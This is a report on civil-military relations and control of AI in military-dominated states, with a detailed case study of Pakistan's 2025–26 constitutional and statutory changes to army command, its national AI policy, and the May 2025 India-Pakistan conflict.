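# Who controls advanced AI in states where the military dominates civilian government

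## What military dominance means and how to tell who controls AI

Most constitutions place the armed forces under civilian authorities such as a president, cabinet or parliament. Civilian control is the ability of those authorities to decide policy, including defence policy, and to have the armed forces carry it out. A state is military-dominated if its armed forces can overrule, bypass or remove the civilian government on matters they care about. In some of these states, a junta (a group of officers) rules directly. Others are hybrid regimes, in which civilians hold elected office but the armed forces hold much of the real power.

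Military-dominated states buy and use artificial intelligence (AI) as other states do. A civilian ministry typically writes the national AI strategy, and diplomats sign the international declarations. But the ministry and the diplomats may not be able to make the army follow these documents, and their power to do so may differ from one decision to the next.

A country can have a very strong army without being military-dominated. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty and nearly 800,000 more in its reserve and guard forces, and since 2001 its military has taken on work that once looked civilian, from intelligence analysis to farm reform. Yet Rosa Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, finds no clear shift of power from civilians to generals over that period, and argues that "centrality, influence, and power are not the same things." President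 Obama dismissed his commander in Afghanistan, and President Biden overruled senior officers when he withdrew from that country in 2021. In the first two months of his second term, President Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and several service leaders. Brooks finds these dismissals disturbing for other reasons, but hardly a sign of military dominance.

Egypt is close to the reverse case. *Civil-Military Relations* (Bruneau and Croissant, 2019) describes its armed forces' record in war as dismal, and their main roles are economic and political. In 2013 they removed an elected president, Mohamed Morsi. One of Rosa Brooks's measures of military power is also less useful in Egypt. She takes the fall in the American defence budget, to 2.7 per cent of national output by 2024, as evidence that the military's power had not grown. Egypt's officers run a large business empire,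 so a small defence budget there would be very weak evidence of limited military power.

Bruneau and Croissant place all such cases on a continuum from full civilian control to complete military dominance. Under military tutelage, which falls partway along, a government holds office but the army keeps the right to step in whenever it perceives a crisis. At the far end, the military controls the government, either through a body that represents the officer corps or through one officer, whom political scientists call a military strongman. Even an unelected civilian leadership can have civilian control on this scale, provided the army carries out its decisions.

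### Four tools for describing an army's power

An army has to be strong enough to do anything civilians ask and subordinate enough to do only what they authorise. Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, treated reconciling these demands as the basic problem of civil-military relations, and scholars have developed several tools for studying it.

The oldest account of civilian control still in daily use comes from the American political scientist Samuel Huntington, who distinguished objective from subjective control in the 1950s. *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (Brooks 2020) describes objective control as an arrangement in which civilians decide on the use of force and a professional officer corps plans and runs the operations without interference. For example, a cabinet decides to patrol a border with drones, and the air staff choose the drones. Subjective control is for forces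 without a professional ethic, such as militias. It requires what NDU Press (2015), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, calls "direct and continuous involvement". For example, a party official sits beside the militia commander and approves each operation.

*Agency Theory*, an article on civil-military relations in Africa, quotes Huntington's later summary of objective control in full. Objective control requires officers to submit to the civilian leaders who make the basic decisions, and requires those leaders to accept an area of military autonomy. In a military-dominated state, the army has the autonomy but does not submit to civilian leaders. The two arrangements can look alike because officers choose the software in both. An observer can tell them apart only when a minister tries to take back that choice.

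Risa Brooks also objects that Huntington's model presumes a clear line between political and military matters. AI makes that line much harder to draw. For example, a decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends actions to a human commander or official. Someone has to set the score at which it flags a person as a suspected fighter. That setting looks technical, but it also determines how many wrongly flagged people the state is prepared to accept, so an officer who sets it alone is making policy, even unintentionally.

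Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, relied less on professional virtue. In *Armed Servants* (2003), the book that *Agency Theory* examines, he borrowed the principal-agent relation from economics, treating civilians as principals who give tasks and officers as agents who perform them. Officers "work" when they pursue what civilians want and "shirk" when they pursue something else, however energetically. By this standard, the army is an interior minister's agent if the minister can audit its face-recognition system and dismiss a general who turns the auditors away, without losing office for trying.

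Civilians choose how closely to monitor the military. They can delegate less, screen the officers they promote, rely on journalists and rival services to report problems, send in auditors, or take a task away. They can punish with budget cuts, forced retirement or military justice. Officers then decide whether to shirk based on how likely they think they are to be caught and, if caught, punished. Economists had mostly treated punishment as automatic, but Feaver dropped that assumption because an army can respond to punishment with a coup. He also stressed the advantage that experts have over the people they advise. *Agency Theory* compares the civilian to a car owner who cannot judge a repair and depends on the mechanic's word. A minister who hears about a secret AI system only from the officers who run it depends on their word in the same way.

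Feaver doubted that his theory would fit countries where the army does not accept that civilians may punish it. *Agency Theory* disputes this, arguing that the two sides still bargain as long as the civilian government is more than a front, and that outsiders can supply some of the punishment that ministers cannot. The Southern African Development Community intervened in Lesotho in 1998 in response to a suspected coup, and the African Union excluded Mauritania after its 2005 coup. The article acknowledges that the Mauritanian coup was not reversed. Here, it seems safest to use Feaver's scheme as a list of things to look for. Where the audit power exists in law but no officer has ever been punished for ignoring it, the theory probably does not fit, as Feaver suspected.

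Alfred Stepan studied the powers that armies keep when they leave office. He wrote *Rethinking Military Politics* (1988, reissued 2020) soon after elected governments had replaced military regimes in Argentina, Uruguay and Brazil. He distinguished the military as government from the military as institution. The institution responds to threats to itself, and according to Carleton College's *Alfred Stepan's Institutional Theory*, a set of teaching notes, South American armies took certain prerogatives out of civilian hands. A military prerogative is a power that the armed forces hold by law or custom and exercise without civilian approval. Officers can give up the presidency and keep their prerogatives. Chile's elected governments, in Bruneau and Croissant's account, inherited an army with strong veto power. A standing right to run the national telephone-interception system would be a military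 prerogative. So would a defence exemption, a clause that exempts military or national-security bodies from a law or treaty, if the armed forces themselves decide what it covers.

The fourth tool is the most useful for AI because it divides the problem into parts. In *Beyond the fallacy of coup-ism*, Croissant and colleagues (2010) criticised much research for considering only coups and ignoring the many other ways officers limit what elected leaders can decide and carry out. They treated civilian control as a distribution of decision-making power across five areas, a scheme that Bruneau and Croissant also adopt. For instance, a general who picks the interior minister has power over elite recruitment, while a parliament that sets the army's budget has some power over military organisation. The last column below gives examples of where AI decisions would fall.

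| Decision area | What it covers | AI decisions that fall in it |
|---|---|---|
| Elite recruitment | How people gain political office and who counts as a legitimate holder of it | Whether a state body may use AI to vet candidates or monitor campaigns |
| Public policy | All national policy outside security and defence | The national AI strategy, privacy law, public data centres |
| Internal security | Law enforcement, counterterrorism, domestic intelligence, border control | Face recognition, phone interception, watch lists |
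| National defence | Security doctrine, deployments abroad, the conduct of war | Whether a decision-support system may recommend targets |
| Military organisation | The forces' money, technology, doctrine, education and personnel | Which chips and models the forces buy, and who learns to run them |

A single label such as "military regime" does not provide enough information to fill in these rows. Bruneau and Croissant put Egypt and China in the same class of clearly nondemocratic states, although officers run national politics in Egypt and a party commands the officers in China. Armies also gain political influence without a change in the country's label. In Indonesia, still a democracy in their classification, former officers gained influence by founding or joining parties and running for office. In Tunisia, also a new democracy when they wrote, terrorism and cross-border crime seem to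 have given the army more influence.

Labelling a hybrid regime civilian or military can mislead, because civilians may control some uses of AI and the military others. The technology ministry, for example, may have real authority over AI in hospitals and tax offices but none over AI that sorts intercepted calls. Someone who classes the whole country as civilian will expect too much of agreements the ministry signs, while someone who classes it as military will miss the areas where the ministry can deliver what it promises.

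### The parts of AI capability and the seven control questions

AI capability also has several parts: chips, data, models, skilled people, and the software and routines that connect a model to the people who act on its output. Different bodies can hold different parts. A finance ministry may pay for a data centre, a telecoms regulator may keep the call records, a university may employ most of the engineers, and an intelligence agency may have the legal right to search what the others have collected. An army with few engineers can still have decisive control if nobody may use the data without its permission.

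Seven control questions, put to every country in turn, make the cases comparable.

1. Who obtains compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI? Budgets, import licences and procurement notices should identify the body that pays for the chips or rents the servers. A purchase by an army-owned company may appear in none of the state's published accounts.
2. Who holds the data? The statute behind an identity register or a SIM-card database normally names a custodian. Custody is only half of it, though. If an intelligence agency has a permanent connection to a civilian register, both of them hold the data, and the evidence for the connection is more likely to turn up in a technical tender or a court file than in the statute.
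3. Who chooses the models? Tenders and contracts help here, and so do the specifications attached to them, because a tender that only one product can satisfy means that somebody chose earlier.
4. Who authorises use? This calls for command charts, rules of engagement and written delegations of authority. The thing to find is an office whose refusal would actually halt an operation.
5. Who can test a system, or stop it? Audit laws and the mandates of privacy regulators give the formal answer, and a defence exemption often cancels it. One documented case of a regulator switching something off outweighs any number of mandates.
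6. Who investigates harm? Court records show whether civilian judges heard a complaint, passed it to a military tribunal or declined to take it. Accountability for how a military is used depends partly on civil-military relations, as the Australian Army Research Centre notes, so the answer here tends to follow from the others.
7. Who makes international commitments, and who carries them out? Constitutions assign the power to sign and ratify. Carrying out a promise about military AI takes an order inside the armed forces, and the search should be for that order, its date and the rank of the officer who issued it.

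A published AI strategy is good evidence of what one ministry wants and which areas it claims authority over, but it cannot settle these questions. It rarely includes a command chart, and its spending plans bind nobody until a budget follows. If it doesn't mention defence, the army may have no AI plans, or the ministry may have no right to write about them. These two explanations lead to opposite conclusions about who is in charge.

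Statutes are better evidence, but they too need checking against practice. In *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, Huntington argues that the framers carefully wrote the US Constitution to secure civilian supremacy over the army they knew, but that the same provisions obstructed civilian control in the twentieth century. If a well-kept constitution can come to work against its purpose, a privacy law with a new regulator can too.

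The most informative records, where they exist, are of disputes that one side lost. For example, a minister and the general staff may have wanted different suppliers, or an agency may have refused a judge's order to release a file. Feaver's account explains why such disputes are more informative than organisation charts, since they show what each side expected to get away with. Records of them are scarce because open disputes are rare when everyone expects the army to win, and because military budgets and command arrangements are often secret. The answer to some of the seven questions will therefore be "unknown", which does not mean that civilians are in control.

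### What a foreign supplier controls

As of the end of 2026, companies in the United States and China make the frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI models. Most military-dominated states therefore import chips and AI services or run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and use without the developer's continuing consent. Foreign actors may therefore have some control over AI in these states.

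Even the US Defense Department has had trouble controlling the AI it uses. In July 2025 the American AI company Anthropic announced an agreement with the department, worth up to $200 million, to prototype frontier AI for national security. By March 2026 the two were openly disputing the company's limits on military use of its models, especially for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) uses the episode to describe how a company without command authority can still shape what an army can do. The company can write restrictions into the model or the terms of service, and it can update the model so that the same request gets a different answer. It can also suspend access, narrow it or raise the price, and the possibility of this gives it bargaining power.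 The customer may be unable to reconstruct why the system refused a request. Over time, staff also adapt their habits to what the product permits.

Much of this no longer applies once an army has downloaded the weights. The developer cannot withdraw or change the copy on the army's own servers, while the operator can log every request and run its own tests. Licence restrictions still formally apply, but a developer abroad has little means of detecting a breach and even less of stopping it. Engineers who hold the weights can often retrain the model to do tasks the developer trained it to refuse. The developer's remaining influence comes mostly from having chosen the training data, with any gaps and errors in them, and from deciding whether to release the weights of the next model.

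Dependence on hardware is harder to escape, because even a downloaded model needs chips to run, and chips need replacing. Davutoğlu argues in an opinion piece, *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, that US export controls on advanced chips limit which states can build AI at scale. But running one copy of a finished model takes far less compute than training it did, so these controls constrain a state that wants to make frontier models more than one that is content to use last year's.

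Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that a government gets the most out of private AI companies by leaving them alone but gets the most control by restraining them or building its own capacity, so it cannot fully have both. They examine four arrangements the United States has used over several decades and find none that was stable. Their theory covers advanced democracies that deal largely with companies under their own law. A country that imports its AI is in a weaker position because it cannot regulate a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. It can bargain over a contract, train its own engineers or download free models.

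Wei and Shu's remedy is for the customer to keep control of six things: which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks pass between models and reviewers, which version runs, what the limits are, the logs, and the final approval of any action. Their argument for this design is conceptual and they do not test it, but the list is sensible. The problem is that they define decision sovereignty as something retained by a state "or authorized military institution", which matters little under firm civilian control but a great deal where the military dominates. An army that runs a downloaded model in its own data centre would do well on all six counts, while the ministries, courts and parliament would have gained nothing. The foreign supplier's terms of use may have been the only outside limit on that army. A civilian government that presses for technological independence could therefore unintentionally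 help the generals remove the last party able to refuse them.

### Why these cases

Pakistan is the hybrid regime among the cases. It has elected civilian offices and a civilian AI policy, but its Defense Forces of Pakistan Act puts army command into law, so its documents give conflicting evidence about who is in control. Its May 2025 conflict with India also helps show what divided control might mean when two nuclear-armed states are exchanging fire.

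In Myanmar, where officers seized power in 2021, there is almost no civilian side to compare with the military. This report includes the case to show what a military government can do with records on its own population when no ministry can refuse, and how much it still depends on outside equipment and expertise.

Bruneau and Croissant class Egypt as ruled by a military strongman, with officers in direct control of national politics, although it has the ministries, strategy documents and international engagement of a state with civilian technology policy. The army's companies make Egypt the best case for examining the first control question, because an army with its own revenue might acquire compute that doesn't appear in any civilian budget.

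China is the comparison case because its army answers to the Communist Party. Bruneau and Croissant treat this as civilian control without democracy, in which party structures run through the armed forces and nobody expects the army to be apolitical. China is therefore not military-dominated by the definition used for the other cases, but a foreign government that negotiates only with its ministries could make much the same mistake there as in Pakistan. China is also the only one of these countries whose companies make frontier models, so the argument about foreign suppliers applies to it much less.

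This report includes Brazil, Argentina and Iran because of their nuclear history. There is no record of international inspections of military AI to study, but inspectors have spent decades dealing with nuclear programmes in which armed forces were involved. That work produced practical ways to check sensitive sites without exposing their secrets, including a set of rules called managed access. Any AI agreement would need to solve the same problem to let inspectors into military data centres.

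## Pakistan: army command in law and a civilian AI policy

Pakistan has had three long periods of direct military rule since independence in 1947, the last ending in 2008. Elected governments have held office since then, but the army has kept much of the power over security and foreign policy. Shehbaz Sharif is the prime minister, and Field Marshal Asim Munir has commanded the army since 2022.

In July 2025 the cabinet approved a National AI Policy, a plan not backed by any statute. Parliament then passed two binding measures: in November 2025, the 27th Amendment to the constitution, which enlarged the army chief's powers, and in August 2026, the Defense Forces of Pakistan Act.

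### What the 27th Amendment changed

The opening clause of Article 243 of the constitution still gives the federal government control and command of the armed forces. The *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (Gazette of Pakistan, 2025) replaced a later clause of the article and added seven new ones. The army chief now also holds a new post, Chief of the Defense Forces. The president appoints him on the prime minister's advice, as he does the heads of the navy and air force. Parliament abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, who had coordinated the three services.

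The navy and air force chiefs used to be formally independent of the army chief. In JURIST's *How Pakistan’s 27th Constitutional Amendment Shields Its Army Chief From Accountability*, law professor Ali Khan accepts that a single chain of command looks efficient and that many countries have one. He objects that even Pakistan's past military regimes did not put this much power in one officer's hands.

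Several of the new clauses protect officers of five-star rank (field marshal or the naval or air force equivalent). Munir is the only such officer, and he received the rank after the conflict with India in May 2025. A five-star officer keeps his rank, privileges and uniform for life. Parliament can remove him from office only by the procedure for impeaching a president, which takes two-thirds of both houses sitting together, while a simple majority can remove a prime minister.

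Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) attaches this protection to the post of Chief of the Defense Forces, but the gazetted text attaches it to the rank. A successor to Munir without a fifth star would therefore lack the protection, and the government could presumably dismiss him by ordinary means. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) restarted Munir's own term from the date of his new appointment, which Chatham House calculates will keep him in post until 2030, past the general election due in 2029.

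A five-star officer also receives the president's immunity. Before the amendment, a president was immune from criminal proceedings only during his term. The amendment made that immunity lifelong, except while a former president holds another public office. It is unclear how this exception would apply to a field marshal, who holds his rank for life. It might expose him to prosecution if he left his command and took a civilian post, or it might never apply to him. Either way, the immunity does not cover the officers under him.

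Parliament also limited judges' power to act on these changes. No court may question a constitutional amendment on any ground. A new Federal Constitutional Court can issue rulings that bind the Supreme Court, and the president appointed its first chief justice on the prime minister's advice. Two Supreme Court judges resigned in protest.

### The Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, section by section

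The Gazette of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* has eight short sections, none of which concerns computing or AI. Section 1 backdates the Act to 13 November 2025, the day the amendment became law.

Under section 2, the Act overrides any conflicting law, expressly including the existing army, air force and navy laws. Rules, instructions and orders issued under the Act have the same priority. Section 6 lets the Chief of the Defense Forces issue such instructions and orders himself. Together, the two sections seem to let an order from the chief override an ordinary statute, which could include a future data-protection law or a law on AI audits. The order would have to serve the purposes of the Act and could not override the constitution. No court appears to have ruled on how far the power goes.

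Section 3 creates a Defense Forces Headquarters under the authority of the chief, who becomes the prime minister's principal military adviser and has operational command and control of all three services. He is also "responsible to the Federal Government" for everything related to that command. This phrase is the Act's main provision for civilian control, but the Act requires no reports from the chief, gives ministers no right to inspect, and sets no penalty for a chief who fails to account for his decisions. In Feaver's terms, the civilians are still the principal, but the Act gives them no new way to monitor or punish their agent.

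Section 4 covers the chief's other powers. He may do whatever is necessary for "multidomain integration", which means making land, sea, air and cyber operations work together, and he oversees all matters that concern more than one service. He may also retire or discharge anyone subject to military law, refuse a resignation, or keep someone in service past the normal age limit. The only exceptions are holders of posts filled under Article 243. They include the naval and air chiefs, whom the president appoints, and the commander of the National Strategic Command, a nuclear post that the prime minister fills on the army chief's recommendation. Abbasi reports in *Pakistan parliament approves bill reshaping military command structure* that some of these decisions would need the prime minister's approval, but the gazetted Act contains no such condition.

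The chief's power over personnel probably matters most for AI. Military AI depends on a small number of trained people, and the chief can keep a colonel in post for years to run a useful project or retire one who objects to how the software is used. An officer who wanted to warn a minister about a faulty system would know that the chief could retire them.

The remaining sections leave some authority with civilians. The federal government may give the chief further powers and make rules for carrying out the Act, and the president may issue orders to resolve conflicts with other laws. Section 8 keeps earlier rules and orders in force where they are consistent with the Act. The November 2025 changes to the Army Act also allow the government to determine the chief's duties. It is unclear whether a cabinet could now use that power to narrow those duties, since the newer Act prevails where the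 two conflict.

### The official case and the critics

The amendment went from cabinet approval to the president's signature in six days. The Act passed the Assembly and the Senate and received the president's assent in one day. The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026) reports that the government introduced the bill through a supplementary agenda on 20 August, together with a change to the law on nuclear command. One opposition member objected that her side had received no copies. The law minister replied that the bills were on members' tablets and that they should "learn to make use of technology". Mahmood Khan Achakzai, the leader of the opposition, asked for two or three days to read and debate the bills. The opposition then boycotted the vote and walked out.

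The government gives its reasons in a statement attached to the National Assembly of Pakistan's *Bill to enact the Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026). It presents the 2025 conflict with India, fought while operations against militants continued in the west, as a model of cooperation between the services, made possible by real-time information and networked forces. It argues that a joint headquarters would make this cooperation permanent. The Prime Minister's Office, quoted in Arab News' *Pakistan president signs into law 27th constitutional amendment*, gave a more modest reason for the earlier changes to the service laws, saying that they brought those laws into line with the amended constitution.

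The argument for joint command has some merit, because aircraft, ships and ground units that share targets need common data formats and someone who can settle disputes between services. But the government's own example partly undercuts this argument, since the services achieved the cooperation it praises under the old command structure. Joint command also doesn't explain lifelong immunity or the two-thirds rule, because an officer can command three services while being as removable as any other general.

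Critics see the same provisions as a transfer of power. Chatham House describes the amendment as formalising hybrid government and dismantling what was left of civilian rule. The UN human rights chief said that it weakened military accountability and exposed the courts to political interference, a charge Pakistan's government called baseless. Khan predicts that civilian governments would be too afraid of a confrontation to exercise oversight, though the government still has formal powers that a determined cabinet could use. This parliament passed the Act quickly, which suggests that it was not looking for a confrontation.

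### The National AI Policy

The Ministry of IT & Telecom's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) is mainly about economic development. It sets targets for training, scholarships, patents and start-ups, and includes several plans for governing AI.

An AI Council is to be the highest body. The federal minister for IT and telecom chairs it. The members are:

- the senior civil servants of the IT, science and planning ministries, and the IT ministry's official for digital and emerging technology
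- the heads of the Higher Education Commission and the Pakistan Digital Authority, which oversees the digitisation of government
- the chief secretaries, who are the top civil servants of the provinces
- one expert each from academia, industry, civil society and citizen advocacy groups
- representatives of sectors "such as healthcare, agriculture, etc."

No listed member comes from the defence ministry, the armed forces, the interior ministry or an intelligence agency. The "etc." might allow for one, though the examples given are of other kinds of members. The Council's tasks are to review progress, coordinate the federal and provincial governments, guide spending from a National AI Fund and issue ethical guidelines. It has no power to order an audit of a specific AI system or to switch one off.

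The second body, the AI Directorate, is closer to a regulator. It is meant to write guidelines on disinformation, privacy breaches and copyright, and to help other bodies adopt AI. The ministry planned to set it up by 2026 inside a National Commission for Personal Data Protection. But that commission depends on a data-protection law that parliament had not passed by August 2025, according to *National Artificial Intelligence Policy 2025* (2025), an analysis by the Pakistani non-profit Digital Rights Foundation.

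The ministry plans a national grid of high-performance computing centres and commercial data centres, which universities and companies would use to train and test models. Funding has been slow to arrive. Dunya News' *Pakistan plans Rs283b AI ecosystem programme* (2026) reports a proposed first-year allocation of Rs185 million for a Rs283 billion programme, less than 0.1 per cent of the total.

The policy's third chapter contains the promises most relevant to safety. The government is to publish a register of the AI systems used in the public sector, require human oversight of critical and high-risk operations, assess high-impact systems throughout their life and carry out regular audits. It also promises a framework for outside auditors to examine automated decisions, with redress for people harmed by them. As written, these promises contain no defence exemption. If "public sector" has its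 ordinary meaning, the register should include the army's AI systems.

Relying on that reading would be a mistake. The Digital Rights Foundation points out that the policy leaves "high risk" undefined, gives the Council no legal basis or means of enforcement, and doesn't settle who is liable when a system causes harm. The policy leaves the legal framework with penalties for later, so there is not yet a duty that would require an explicit exemption.

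### Is the AI Council working?

The Council does not seem to have started work. In February 2026 officials told Dawn (*Implementation of AI policy falters months after approval*, 2026) that the government had delayed it because the planned membership was "too bureaucratic" and included too few AI experts. The provinces had also not replied to a request for comments. Officials could point to real activity in only one of the policy's six areas, training and public awareness. No authority was overseeing the data centres that companies were already building.

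Despite its headline, ProPakistani's *Govt Forms Pakistan’s First-Ever AI Council to Guide Policy, Funding* describes only nominations, with formal notification still to come. A mid-February article in The Express Tribune also reported that the Council awaited notification, and that the government wanted foreign experts on it. In September 2026, IANS's *Pakistan lacks resources, mechanisms to achieve its ambitious AI plans* (2026) relayed another outlet's report that the Council did not yet exist. This is weaker evidence because it is secondhand and an Indian news agency is not a neutral observer of Pakistan, but it agrees with what Pakistani officials had said seven months earlier.

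Other civilian bodies have meanwhile gained some authority. The Prime Minister's Office requires federal ministries to get the Digital Authority's clearance before they create or fill AI posts, according to ProPakistani's *PM Gives Pakistan Digital Authority Direct Control Over Hiring for AI Jobs* (2026). By August the Authority was advertising for an adviser to help design standards and oversight for AI. Sheikh (2026), in *New toy, old system*, takes this as a sign that the government was still building the means to enforce its commitments.

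The newest and potentially most important rule requires federal bodies to consult the IT ministry about their use of AI, their cybersecurity and the protection of their data. Malik (2026), in *Pakistan Requires Federal Agencies to Consult IT Ministry on AI, Cybersecurity*, reports that the government introduced it by amending the Rules of Business, which govern how federal bodies take decisions. A body can apparently go ahead despite the ministry's objections, because the rule requires only consultation. It is also unclear from Malik's report whether the rule covers the armed forces. The defence ministry is clearly a federal body, but a combat unit or a service headquarters may not count as one. If the chief ordered his staff not to consult, he might cite section 2 of the Defense Forces Act. The IT ministry could answer that the Rules of Business rest directly on the constitution, which an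 ordinary act cannot override.

### The military's place in the policy

One clause of the AI policy, 3.6(c), appears to cover the security forces. It calls for audits of how "data-sensitive organizations", such as banks and security agencies, use open-source AI frameworks. This would be a sensible place to start, because no foreign developer is monitoring an army that runs open-weight models on its own servers. But the clause doesn't define security agencies, which could mean the police, the intelligence services, the army or all of them. It also names no auditor and wouldn't cover systems that an agency bought from a company or built itself. There is no public sign that anyone has carried out such an audit.

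The armed forces may have helped write the policy. Aneel Salman, who chaired the drafting committee, lists them among its participants in *How AI Policy 2025 can shape a digital future for all* (Salman 2025). The policy's acknowledgements have thirteen entries for the committee, none of them an armed-forces body. An officer may have taken part without being listed, or Salman may have had a wider consultation in mind. The Digital Rights Foundation complained at the time that the ministry had not disclosed whom it consulted. Salman also counts civil society among the participants, but the Foundation says that it was excluded from the core process.

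If officers did take part, they may have accepted civilian rules that contain no exemption for them, or they may have seen no need for an exemption from a document that could not bind them. The second seems more likely to me, given how little the policy can enforce.

The armed services have their own AI bodies. The air force opened a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020, and the army placed a Center for Emerging Technologies in its Cyber Command in 2022. Neither appears in the AI policy, whose planned Centres of Excellence are a separate civilian network. Very little else about the two military centres is documented. Their names suggest research and software development, but don't indicate whether either centre supplies tools to combat units, advises on purchases or mostly trains staff.

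Press claims about the centres may be exaggerated even when Pakistani and Indian media agree, because Pakistani media have a reason to make the centres sound advanced and Indian media have a reason to make them sound dangerous. A tender naming one of the centres as the customer, or a published order assigning it a role in operations, would be better evidence.

### The seven control questions

In the table below, "documented" means a law, an official text or a news report supports the answer. "Inferred" means the answer follows from the command structure or from the lack of a civilian body with the necessary power.

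| Question | Civilian bodies | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Who obtains compute? | The IT ministry and its planned centres (documented, barely funded) | The services themselves (inferred); quantities and suppliers unknown |
| Who holds the data? | The national identity register, the tax authority and other agencies (documented) | Military intelligence has legal access to phone traffic (documented); any use of AI on it is unknown |
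| Who chooses the models? | Each federal body, after consulting the IT ministry (documented) | The services (inferred); the models are unknown |
| Who authorises use? | Each federal body (inferred) | The chain of command under the Chief of the Defense Forces (documented for operations, inferred for AI) |
| Who can test or stop a system? | The AI Directorate and outside auditors (documented as plans only) | The chief (inferred); any independent tester is unknown |
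| Who investigates harm? | The courts (inferred); no AI liability rules (documented) | The army, or an inquiry that the cabinet appoints (inferred) |
| Who makes and carries out international commitments? | Ministers sign (documented) | Any order that puts a commitment into effect is unknown |

An AI policy can give the wrong picture of a ministry's power. In July 2024 the IT ministry, which is supposed to lead on responsible AI, issued a notification that allows officers of Inter-Services Intelligence, the main military-led intelligence agency, to intercept calls and messages on national-security grounds. The ministry may have agreed with the interception or had little choice. Either way, the notification gives little reason to think the ministry could now restrict what software the agency runs on the intercepted data.

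The civilian government is at least active on international AI commitments. Deputy Prime Minister Ishaq Dar told the Senate in October 2026 that Pakistan had signed the founding document of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a China-led body based in Shanghai (Radio Pakistan, *Govt implementing national AI ecosystem, Senate informed*, 2026). Pakistan has also made proposals on military AI at the United Nations. There is no public order requiring the armed forces to change anything because of the signing or the proposals.

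### If a targeting aid fails

Suppose an army unit near the Afghan border uses a decision-support system that scores buildings on how likely they are to be militant positions. The system gives a high score to a house where a family is holding a wedding, an officer approves a strike, and eleven people die. An investigator would want to know which version of the software was running, what score triggered a recommendation, what data the system used, and how long the officer looked at the result, but this information would probably be on army computers.

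The army could investigate first. Commanders can convene a military court of inquiry, and the Chief of the Defense Forces could order one in any of the three services. He could also decide against it, and he has the power to retire a subordinate who keeps pressing for one.

The IT minister could do very little. Even if the AI Council were meeting, it would have no power to demand the logs. If the new consultation rule covers the army, the minister might complain that the army had adopted the system without consulting the ministry.

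The cabinet has the clearest civilian power. Under the Pakistan Commissions of Inquiry Act of 2017, the federal government can appoint a commission on a matter of public importance, and the commission can summon witnesses and documents as a civil court can. The chief is also responsible to the government for his command, so the prime minister could ask him for an explanation. The Defense Forces Act gives him no express right to refuse.

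In practice, he could still do so in several ways. He could declare the logs secret, or issue an instruction about operational records and argue that section 2 places it above the 2017 Act. He could also hand over a summary that nobody outside the army could check. A cabinet that wanted to compel him would eventually have to threaten to remove him, and while Munir is in post, that requires the votes of two-thirds of parliament.

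Pakistan has a precedent for a civilian inquiry into a military failure. In 2011 the government appointed a commission under a Supreme Court judge to examine how Osama bin Laden had lived undetected in Abbottabad and how American forces had reached him. Senior officers gave evidence, but the government kept the report secret, and the public read it only because Al Jazeera obtained a copy in 2013. So a cabinet can order an inquiry and have generals testify, but the families in the wedding case might never see its findings.

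The families could also go to court themselves. The Federal Constitutional Court can make orders to enforce fundamental rights, but under the 27th Amendment it can do so only after someone applies. Article 199 of the constitution, which predates the amendment, bars the high courts from making orders about members of the armed forces in matters arising from their service. If both a court martial and an ordinary criminal court could try the officer who approved the strike, the Army Act would let a designated officer choose between them. If the criminal court objected, the federal government would decide. Munir would be immune, so the risk of prosecution would fall mainly on those who had the least say in adopting the software.

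The government could improve its position without a new statute. Section 5 of the Defense Forces Act lets it make rules for carrying out the Act, including the chief's responsibility to the government. Such a rule could require the services to preserve the logs of any system that recommends targets and to give them to a civilian inquiry on request. Under section 2, the rule would have the same priority over other laws as the chief's orders.

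## The India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025 and the risk of escalation

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought each other for four days in May 2025. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, calls the conflict their most severe military confrontation since the 1971 war. The Defense Forces of Pakistan Act did not exist yet, and Munir commanded only the army.

The fighting followed a terrorist attack on 22 April, when gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of organising the attack. Pakistan denied it and called the attack a false-flag operation. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reconstructs what happened next from official briefings, satellite images and debris:

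- **7 May:** Shortly after midnight, India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure, avoiding military targets. Within hours Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft, possibly four.
- **8 May:** Overnight, Pakistan apparently sent drones towards western and northern India. In the morning India attacked air-defence radars in Pakistan, including one in Lahore.
- **9 May:** Both sides attacked with drones again. That evening, US Vice President JD Vance called India's prime minister to warn of a dramatic escalation.
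- **10 May:** India hit at least eleven sites, including Nur Khan air base near the capital. Pakistan fired ballistic missiles at India, which it had never done before. A ceasefire followed in the evening.

Fewer than 200 people appear to have died. Both governments tried to limit their attacks, but they did not always recognise each other's limits. Pakistan's military spokesmen denied sending any drones on the night of 7 May, so the Pakistani public saw India's attack on Pakistani radars as fresh aggression. A minister who relied on the military's public account would have made the same mistake.

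### Who decided on the Pakistani side

On 7 May the National Security Committee, which the prime minister chairs and the service chiefs attend, authorised the armed forces to respond. Its statement left the time, place and manner open. Two days later the military's spokesman rejected calls for de-escalation and said that India would get an answer "in our own timing".

Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar explained the final round by telling Reuters, in an interview that BusinessWorld carried, that India's strike on Nur Khan "left us with no option but to retaliate." The timing makes this doubtful. Indian officials reported missile attacks on their air bases after 1.40 a.m. (1.10 a.m. in Pakistan), and India hit Nur Khan at about 2.30 a.m. Pakistani time. If the Indian officials were right, Pakistan began firing missiles before the strike Dar cited. He may have meant only the larger operation that followed,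 or he may have been repeating what officers told him.

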